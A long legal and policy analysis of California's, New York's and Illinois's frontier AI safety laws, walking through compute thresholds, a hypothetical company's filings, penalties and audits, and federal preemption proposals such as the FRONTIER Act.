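
Elm could extend its own duties by how it words its framework. Suppose the framework promises a biological-weapons test for "every model we release", and staff skip the test for a small one. The Attorney General could argue that Elm failed to comply with its own framework, which the laws penalize without mentioning model size. Elm could answer that the statutes define a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk as coming from frontier models, so its promise about smaller models was voluntary. Neither argument is clearly right. A cautious lawyer would advise Elm to write "every frontier model" instead, and the public would then lose a promise that might have been enforceable.

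### Whether companies publish for smaller models anyway

The leading companies seem to publish safety reports even for models trained below 10^26 operations. Anthropic published a risk report on Opus 4.6, which Nesov places below that threshold. OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not on Epoch AI's May list of models above the threshold.

These examples are uncertain because neither company has published how much computing it used to train each model. But they suggest that companies decide whether to release safety documents based on how important a model is, not on whether the law requires them. The gap is therefore smaller in practice than in law for now. However, a company can stop publishing voluntary documents when they become inconvenient, which is most likely when the results are bad. Outsiders cannot see whether a company sends the state confidential reports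 about smaller models, so the practical gap there is unknown.

### Other ways to draw the line

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering factors such as its capabilities and number of users, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the rules by training efficiently.

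The test in New York's June 2025 bill combined computing with cost, so comparing it with the other tests requires estimating training costs. If a chip performing a million billion operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would cost about $61 million to train, the student $28 million and its teacher $111 million.

| Test | Model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in two stages | Student model with 5 × 10^25 | Cedar's model with 8 × 10^25 |
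|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Yes | Probably not | No |
| New York's June 2025 bill | No, because it cost under $100 million | Yes, because it cost over $5 million | No |
| A threshold of 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The June bill would have covered the distilled student model but not a model trained with twice as much computing. Still, its clause on distilled models closed a real gap.

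A Michigan bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing. A spending test can cover a company that spends heavily across many models without ever doing one enormous training run. It does not identify which of the company's models need attention, so it works best as a test for developers, combined with a separate test for models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such a combination, covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Anthropic proposed this in June, six months before Kaplan's statement, and the lower threshold would probably cover many of its own models.

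Some proposals would base coverage on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds meant to capture very large developers. The federal government's unpublished voluntary framework also seems to define its scope by capability. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

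This approach addresses the actual concern, but it is circular as a legal test. A developer would have to measure a model's dangerous abilities to learn whether the law required it to measure them, and it would not know the answer until much of the training was done. Companies and outsiders also disagree about measurements, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over long-range autonomy. And a standard tied to "today's most advanced" models would change whenever somebody released a better one.

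Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model that gained its hacking skills mostly through reinforcement learning could have an unremarkable loss. The state laws' count of computing operations includes reinforcement learning. Replacing that count with loss alone would cover some capable models trained below 10^26 operations, but could miss models above that threshold whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning.

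### The case for a simple computing threshold

A developer decides how many chips to use and for how long before a training run, so it can estimate the total number of operations in advance. It can then write its framework and set up security for the weights before the model exists. A court can also apply a threshold based on operations without deciding how dangerous a model is, and a small university laboratory can quickly tell that the law does not apply to it.

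The threshold only needs to be roughly right, because models that exceed it are not banned. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has to do some extra paperwork. A capability test would also give developers a reason to underestimate their models or test them less, whereas to reduce the operation count they would have to give up computing that might have improved the model.

Kaplan's statement weakens this case by showing that 10^26 is now too high to cover some leading models, but that is a reason to try a lower threshold before abandoning the method. Lowering it to 10^25 would have raised the count on Epoch AI's May list from three models to about eighteen, which a state office could still manage. The revenue test would continue to exempt small companies from the heavier duties. If training keeps getting more efficient, however, the lower threshold will become outdated too. A durable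 law would need a way to change the threshold quickly or to add particular models below it.

### Who can change the definitions

The threshold is part of each statute, so no state agency can lower it alone. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can adjust the threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions less than a month after Kaplan's statement. SB 53 requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It also favors tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers have to disclose how much computing they use.

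Others in California have moved faster. On 18 November, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that phrase would mean the standards have no size threshold.

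Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more specific change, AB 1, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it would lower the model threshold to 10^25 operations. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, so the bill starts with unusually strong backing. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 the same day, which would limit how much computing the largest developers devote to AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 operations.

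Starting in 2028, New York's AI office, DIGIT, can recommend changes in its yearly report. Before then, it could use its power to implement the act and propose a rule on how much of a teacher model's computing counts toward a model distilled from it, though a developer could object that the rule rewrote the act's definition. DIGIT could also try to require registered developers to disclose the computing behind all their models. Neither step would help with a company like Cedar, which never has to register.

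In Illinois, the General Assembly would have to amend the act. That need not take long, judging by how quickly the audit requirement passed.

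## One company under three laws: filings, deadlines and penalties

Maple, a hypothetical AI company in San Francisco, sells a chatbot nationwide and has offices in New York and Chicago. It is privately held, has trained a frontier model and had $600 million in revenue in 2026. It therefore narrowly qualifies as a large frontier developer in all three states at the start of 2027. Any fixed compliance cost takes a far larger share of Maple's revenue than of Google's, so Maple is a good test of whether three laws are too many.

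The laws count revenue from the preceding calendar year, so Maple's status can change every January. If it earned only $490 million in 2027, it would not have to be audited in 2028. This example assumes instead that its revenue stays at $600 million.

### What Maple can write once and what it must file again

| How often Maple must do the work | Duty | States |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for all three states | Safety framework | All three (Illinois from 2028) |
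| | Transparency report at each release | All three |
| Again for each state | Summaries of risk from internal use | All three |
| | Reports of critical safety incidents | All three |
| | Disclosure statement and fee | New York and Illinois |
| For one state only | Annual compliance audit | Illinois (from 2028) |

Maple publishes the framework and the transparency reports on its own website, so one copy of each can satisfy every state if it meets the strictest of the three laws. New York's law is the strictest for the framework because it requires detail. For the transparency report, Illinois's is the strictest because only Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

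One internal whistleblower channel can likewise serve California and Illinois. It may also have to serve Connecticut, which has adopted similar protections with the same computing and revenue thresholds. WSGR Data Advisor reports that Connecticut's ban on retaliation began on 1 October 2026 and that companies must have an anonymous channel by 1 January 2027.

No state accepts a filing made to another state. New York and Illinois ask for nearly the same names, owners and contacts in their disclosure statements, but Maple must still file one in each state. All three laws have clauses that accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of a state duty, but those clauses don't cover other states' rules.

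A company that relied on published summaries could get some of these rules wrong. KPMG's comparison of the three laws lists the disclosure statement, the administration fee and the $1,000 daily penalty only for Illinois, but the New York State Senate's text of the New York law also contains all three. Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, state that New York's law uses a $100 million computing-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties, but both come from the version that the legislature repealed.

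### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

This calendar assumes that Maple files its first disclosure statements on 1 January 2027 and that its auditor finishes on 1 September 2028.

| Date | What Maple must do | Filings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | File disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | 2 |
| During 2027 | Send quarterly internal-use summaries to three agencies | 12 |
| 1 January 2028 | Renew the Illinois statement; Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | 1 |
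| During 2028 | Send quarterly internal-use summaries to three agencies | 12 |
| By 1 October 2028 | Publish the redacted audit report and send it to two Illinois offices | 2 |
| 1 January 2029 | Renew both statements | 2 |

That makes 14 routine filings in 2027 and 15 in 2028, most of them copies. Maple could cover the twelve yearly summaries by writing four documents and sending each to three agencies, unless one agency's form requires something the others don't.

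Maple could also ask for a different schedule. California lets it choose any reasonable one, while New York has to agree. It is unclear from the wording of Illinois's clause whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to later updates. Maple would send ten summaries a year if it moved to a half-yearly schedule in California alone, and six if all three states accepted that schedule.

Some filings depend on events. Maple would have to report a critical safety incident to four offices, because Illinois requires separate reports to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If Maple sent all the reports within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, it would also meet California's longer deadline. A new investor who bought 5% of Maple would probably count as a material change to both disclosure statements, so a company that raises money every year may have to file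 both every year, even though New York's normally lasts two years.

The fees are harder to predict. Illinois and New York both charge large developers a "pro rata" share of program costs without defining the term, and Illinois can add any deficit from earlier years. If each state's program cost $5 million a year and six companies split the costs equally, Maple would pay about $1.7 million in total, or 0.3% of its revenue. If the states instead split the costs in proportion to revenue, and Maple earned 0.1% of the six companies' combined revenue, it would pay $10,000.

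### What one false statement could cost

In 2028 Maple skips a biological-weapons test that it promised in its framework. It then states on its website that it has followed the framework. Each of the three attorneys general can seek up to $1 million for that false statement if it is a first violation, so Maple could owe up to $3 million, or 0.5% of its revenue.

The maximum penalties differ if Maple later makes another false statement. California's penalty section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a maximum of $1 million "per violation", even for repeat violations. New York and Illinois each allow up to $3 million. The second statement could therefore cost Maple up to $7 million, about 1.2% of its revenue.

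| | California | New York | Illinois | Total | Share of Maple's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false statement | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | 0.5% |
| Repeat | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $7 million | 1.2% |

An earlier version of California's bill capped penalties at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If California had kept that cap, Maple's first false statement could have cost $12 million.

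How the states count violations may matter more than the ceilings. Maple broke its framework by skipping the test, which is a separate violation from the false statement about it. New York and Illinois could treat the statement as a "subsequent" violation because it came later, which would raise its ceiling to $3 million. The maximum for both violations would then be $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two states, or $10 million in total. Neither statute reserves the higher ceiling for companies that offend again after a court has penalized them, though Maple could argue for that rule, and it would be a sensible one.

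The penalties also depend on the year of the violation. If Maple had skipped the test in 2027, before Illinois's framework duty began, the state's Attorney General could point out that the penalty section has no start date of its own, but a penalty for breaking a duty not yet in force would be hard to defend. Illinois's ban on false statements, however, applies from January 2027. Maple already has a framework because California requires one, so lying about it that year could bring a penalty in all three states.

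None of the three laws reduces Maple's penalty because it has already paid another state. Each law makes its duties "cumulative", meaning they add to a company's duties under other laws and leave existing remedies in place. The attorneys general might still negotiate a joint settlement, as they often do in consumer cases. The statutes also tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so maximum penalties would probably be rare.

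Even the maximum would mean little to the largest companies. For a developer with $60 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.005%.

### Three attorneys general reading the same words

Suppose Maple promises in its framework to run a biological test "before release". It gives fifty business customers early access to a new model and finishes the test a week later, before opening the model to everyone. Maple interprets "release" as the public launch. California's Attorney General might accept that. New York's might reply that the customers were third parties, so Maple had already deployed the model in the law's sense.

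Neither reading would bind the other state, though a California court's interpretation might persuade a New York judge. A reassuring letter from one state's attorney general would not protect Maple from another state's. However, if Maple fought a case in California and the court found that the test came too late, Maple might not be able to dispute the date in New York, because courts sometimes stop a party from relitigating a factual question it has already lost.

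Maple's safest course is to choose wording that holds up under the least friendly reading. It could promise a test "before any customer gains access, including in a preview", and keep that promise, or it could delete the promise. Having three possible plaintiffs makes ambiguous wording more dangerous, but a company could respond by making its promise either clearer or weaker.

### How an Illinois audit could lead to a case elsewhere

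Maple must publish its first audit report by 1 October 2028. The auditor has listed the missing test as a material deviation from the framework. Only Illinois requires the report, but anyone can read it on Maple's website, including officials in California and New York.

Maple has one framework, so if an auditor working under Illinois law finds that Maple broke it, the same facts suggest a violation in California and New York. Both states can use the finding, although neither requires an audit.

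In New York, the report would probably go to the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced in November. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes the unit's work as enforcing state AI laws, investigating potential harms and helping to develop policy. The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division (James, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in that division, will lead the unit and that the office is still hiring.

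The audit report alone might not win a case, because courts often don't accept a written statement as proof of its contents unless its writer testifies, though there are many exceptions. But the Illinois text requires the report to list the people who worked on the audit and describe the information they reviewed, so an attorney general would know whom to question and which records to demand.

Maple might want to redact the finding. It would find it hard to claim that the lack of a test is a trade secret. It could argue more plausibly that disclosing which model went untested for weapons risks would endanger public safety, though that argument would be weaker if Maple had since run the test or withdrawn the model.

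If an auditor found that Maple had followed its framework and Maple then said so, the audit would be good evidence for the defense that Maple's statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defense does not cover breaking the framework itself, so Maple could still owe a penalty for skipping the test even if the auditor had missed it.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. Maple would not have to publish the result, and it could fix problems before 2028. But California law already requires Maple to follow its framework, so a trial audit in 2027 might create a written record of a violation there. Maple's lawyers would probably commission the audit themselves in the hope that legal privilege would keep it confidential. Even if it did, once Maple's managers knew about a skipped test, they could no longer say in good faith that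 the company had followed its framework.

Other information will also pass between states. California and New York define "large frontier developer" the same way, so a company on New York's public list would struggle to argue in California that it isn't one. New York's AI office can also share confidential reports with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. Maple should assume that officials may compare what it told each state.

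### Whether this is a costly patchwork

Commentators disagree about how much the three laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork", and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard". But Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences between New York's and California's laws "modest". DLA Piper finds that where those two states differed, Illinois generally chose the more robust version.

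If that is right, Maple could follow the strictest rule in each category and ignore the rest. This works well for the contents of documents and for deadlines. A framework detailed enough for New York is detailed enough for California, and a report that meets a 72-hour deadline also meets a 15-day one. No duty in any of the three laws seems to force Maple to break another.

Following the strictest rule doesn't work for filings, since Maple still has to send the strictest disclosure statement to two states. One attorney general could also still read Maple's framework differently from the others. The strictest rule may change too, because New York's AI office can write new rules and California reviews its definitions every year. Still, the duplicate filings are cheap. Eight of the twelve yearly summaries are extra copies, and if a lawyer charging $500 an hour spent five hours adapting each copy,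 Maple would pay $20,000 a year.

Estimates of the total cost are much less certain. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Tripling the higher figure to cover three states gives about $1.7 million, or 0.3% of Maple's revenue.

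Tripling is too pessimistic, because Maple writes most of the documents only once and has had to follow California's law since 2026. The hours may also be wrong. Rinehart's June 2025 article lists regular outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases among the bill's requirements, but New York's final law has neither. Nobody has compared the chatbots' answers with the hours a real company spent. The wide range of answers may only reflect how unpredictable chatbots are, though Rinehart treats it as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be.

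*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an article from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, used a similar method, and its results give some reason to doubt the chatbots. It had chatbots act as compliance officers facing a California rule on risk assessments. Claude and Grok estimated that the first year would take 400 to 580 hours, ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, and the official figure was 120. The article calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" and offers chatbots as an alternative, but their estimates differ by up to a factor of six, so they are not obviously more reliable.

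The audit is probably Maple's largest cost. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, or 1,100 hours, for a single question. If an auditor spent that long on each of the ten subjects of a safety framework and charged an assumed $300 an hour, Maple would pay $3.3 million. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the subjects should be easier to check and Maple is much smaller than Anthropic. But the maximum penalty for not having an audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a thorough audit did cost $3.3 million, Maple could save money by refusing one, though it would have to explain the refusal to its customers and the Attorney General.

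The complaint about cost is more persuasive against Illinois's audit than against having three laws. Rinehart warned in 2025 that legislators might end up with "regulatory theater". His institution, AEI, has since been more favorable to the basic approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

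The burden would grow if more states copied the laws without accepting one another's filings. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If both passed and required the same quarterly summaries, Maple would send twenty a year instead of twelve. Each extra copy would take little work to send, but each new law could also bring another fee, another attorney general and perhaps another audit.

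## Federal preemption and the clauses that defer to federal rules

Congress could replace Maple's three sets of duties with a single federal one, or cancel them without replacing them. The president can't do either alone. The Trump administration has tried repeatedly since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

### What can displace a state law

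Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Federal law includes the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies adopt under authority from Congress.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue California, but not to cancel California's law, because Congress has not given the president that power. The department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution.

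Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states from regulating a subject. A court can also infer preemption, most simply when a company cannot obey both the state and the federal law. No federal statute currently sets rules for how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the three state laws have little federal law to conflict with.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

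EPIC's reply is too broad, since a valid FTC regulation can override a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and a court can interpret it differently. The theory also fits the frontier laws poorly because they do not regulate a model's answers. The FTC seems concerned about state rules that make those answers less accurate, and Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring.

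### The administration's attempts so far

The most direct attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, which Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). None of the three frontier laws was yet in force, and the moratorium could have blocked them all. In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a new Republican push. Its supporters hoped to use the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the final version left preemption out.

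President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also can't receive part of the money in a federal broadband program. This funding condition gives states a reason to repeal those laws but does not void them.

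A state can weaken a law before a court rules on it, as Colorado did with its 2024 AI Act. After the Justice Department and xAI both sued over the act, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The suits may not have been the main reason, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the act since it passed.

The task force has taken no visible action against the frontier laws. WSGR Data Advisor reported in July 2026 that California's and New York's laws had faced no federal challenge, and none of the three states' laws appears to have faced one as of early December.

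On 20 March 2026 the White House published nonbinding recommendations for a federal law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". CSIS describes the goal as a light-touch law that would preempt existing and future state AI legislation.

The administration became more interested in safety in April, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June instead created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. This framework does not conflict with the state laws, because a company can let federal experts test a model and still publish the transparency report that California requires.

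### Whether the laws burden interstate commerce

The December order told the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

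One argument for federal preemption is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates the model's development regulates it for everyone. For example, a developer cannot follow its safety framework for customers in Illinois and ignore it for customers in Indiana.

The Supreme Court weakened the argument that a state law is invalid because it burdens businesses in other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose the Californian market. The Court still rejected the pork producers' challenge, holding that large effects outside a state do not by themselves make a law invalid and that the main concern is discrimination in favor of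 local businesses.

The frontier AI laws apply equally to in-state and out-of-state companies. California's law falls heavily on companies based in California. New York's and Illinois's laws fall mostly on companies based elsewhere, but neither exempts local competitors.

A court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies equally if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply this test. A challenger could point to the repeated filings and the risk that many more states will require their own. The states could answer that companies write the main documents only once, that extra copies take little work, and that preventing mass deaths is an important local benefit. Nobody has measured how much the laws reduce that risk, so a judge would have little evidence of the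 benefit to weigh against the burden.

Challengers have a better argument about models that a company uses only internally. California's pork law applied to sales in California, while the frontier laws also cover models that nobody has sold. Read literally, Illinois's framework duty applies to a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. Applying the law that way might fail, because the Court in *Ross* distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A court could avoid the problem by limiting the law to developers that do business in Illinois. New York's territorial limit already largely avoids it.

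### Whether the laws compel speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

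A developer could make a similar argument about SB 53. The law requires the developer to publish its view of when a model becomes dangerous and how it has assessed that danger. A company that thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated must still publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

That year, in the same court, NetChoice, the trade association that opposed Illinois's audit, won a case even more relevant to SB 53. It had challenged a California law that required online services to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Like SB 53, that law required companies to write about the risks of their own products.

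The states' main reply is that courts apply a more lenient test to laws that require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. A state can generally compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably serve its interests and do not unduly burden the business. A model's release date, its score on a test and the involvement of outside evaluators are all facts. The two Ninth Circuit cases also differ because they concerned companies' opinions about lawful speech, while the frontier laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

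That reply works better for test scores than for conclusions. Whether a score means that a model "could pose a catastrophic risk" is a judgment, and a developer might reasonably call it controversial. A court could therefore uphold most of the transparency report requirements but strike down the one to summarize risk assessments. According to SB 53's text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, the rest of the act would survive if a court invalidated one part. Incident reports are easier to defend because they are mostly factual and go to officials in confidence.

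The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so courts could strike down a disclosure requirement in California and uphold the same requirement elsewhere. A lawsuit might also be slow to come, since several of the largest developers supported these laws and have less reason to sue than a trade association does.

### Why the Illinois audit is more exposed

WSGR Data Advisor suggests that Illinois's law may be more exposed to a federal challenge than other AI safety laws because it requires an annual audit. Its reasons are partly legal but mostly political, since the audit goes further than the administration appears to want states to go.

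Under the Commerce Clause, the entire cost of the audit counts as a burden of the Illinois law, because only Illinois requires Maple to have one. The auditor will also spend most of its time examining decisions that Maple's staff made in San Francisco. By contrast, Maple would have to write a safety framework for New York even if California had never passed its law.

The audit also raises a new speech problem, because the developer must publish someone else's criticism of it on its own website. An auditor's conclusion that Maple did not "substantially comply" is partly an opinion, and Maple may disagree with it.

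Illinois could reply that public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions under federal securities law. States also routinely make businesses pay for outside inspections, such as those of elevators. And the auditor mostly compares the developer's conduct with promises the developer chose to make. Illinois probably has the better case, but a challenger would have stronger arguments there than in California or New York. If a court struck down the publication rule, the legislature could require companies to send the report only to the state.

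### The bills in Congress

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws. The draft also borrowed from Illinois, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes its requirement for audits twice a year by licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

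The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes one of them, Scott Peters, praising the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies much of the state laws, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. It is stricter in several ways:

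- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little.
- The compliance auditor would have access to staff and computer systems, while Illinois guarantees access only to "materials".
- A company would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. This would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, if the models involved were above the computing threshold.
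- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

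The word "new" could cause disputes. A state might argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. A company would answer that the ban on "enforcing" such laws, and the sponsors' own summary, show that Congress meant to displace existing ones. "New" might also mean additional to the federal duties, which could let a state keep enforcing a rule identical to the federal one. Congress could settle this by naming the three laws in the bill.

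States would keep some powers under any of these readings, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. Attorney General Bonta could probably continue his suit against OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law. California's register of auditors would probably survive too, since it regulates auditors, not developers. Whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas, which concern disclosures by the company, not its employees.

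### What the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from fixing

Section 9's preemption would cover state rules for all AI developers, but the federal duties would apply only to developers with models above 10^26 operations. Cedar, the hypothetical company whose capable models all fall below that threshold, would have no federal duties, and states could not impose such duties themselves. California's AB 1, which would lower the state's threshold to 10^25, would be largely unenforceable. The Commerce Department could raise the federal threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

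The bill could also free Maple from most of its current duties. It defines a large frontier developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. If Maple had spent only $700 million, federal law would not require it to have a safety framework or an audit, and states could no longer require them either. Maple would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

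On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. A federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but California could keep a lower computing threshold.

It is harder to say which audit is "more protective". Illinois's audit covers transparency reports and misleading statements as well as the safety framework, while the FRONTIER Act's covers only the framework. But the federal auditor could demand interviews. A court that compared the audits point by point might keep parts of both, leaving Maple with two overlapping audits. A court that compared them as a whole would have to decide whether scope or access matters more. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by specifying who makes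 the comparison and how.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. This improves the chances of a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a floor, since his administration has asked for a law that overrides stronger state laws.

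### How each state accepts a federal rule

The three states also planned for federal rules that do not preempt their laws. Each law has a federal equivalence clause that lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for some of its own requirements. A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to the state. Unlike with preemption, the state decides whether a federal rule can substitute for its requirements, but it must withdraw the designation if the rule stops meeting the state's conditions.

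| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole act |
| Must it match the state's incident reporting? | Yes, or be stricter | Yes, or be stricter | Yes, or be stricter |
| Must it require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer send the state copies of federal reports? | No | Yes | No |
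| How the state designates it | By regulation, if it chooses | By regulation, if it chooses | On the agency's website |

Under California's clause, a developer that follows the federal rule complies with "this section," which contains the duty to report incidents, including the 24-hour rule for emergencies. The duties to publish a safety framework and to send summaries of internal risk are in another section, so a federal rule cannot replace them. New York's clause has the same scope, but the New York State Senate's text requires the developer to send its federal incident reports to the state's AI office at the same time. New York would therefore still receive the reports under a federal rule, while California might have to request them from the federal government.

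Illinois's clause is broader because a developer that follows the designated federal rule complies with "this Act", not only its reporting section. It is also harder to use because the federal rule must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act and require comparable outside audits.

The Illinois act counts meeting the federal standard as compliance only "to the extent" that the developer meets it, so it is unclear how many of the act's duties a developer would be excused from. A developer could argue that full compliance with the federal rule satisfies every part of the act, including registration, fees and whistleblower protection. Illinois could reply that following a federal rule on audits cannot satisfy a duty that the rule does not cover. The state's reading seems better, because the developer's reading would let it stop protecting whistleblowers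 by complying with a federal law that did not cover them.

The audit condition is also flawed. It requires federal audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but Illinois's own audit does not cover the duty to report incidents to the state. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit word for word might therefore fail the condition. The FRONTIER Act's audit has the same gap, but the bill requires a developer's framework to cover how it responds to incidents, and an auditor would review that response if the framework covered it. The Illinois agency could reasonably treat this as "substantially equivalent", though a strict reader could object.

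In all three states, a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. For example, if Maple relied on a federal reporting rule and missed its deadline, it would lose the clause's protection, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty even if federal officials did nothing.

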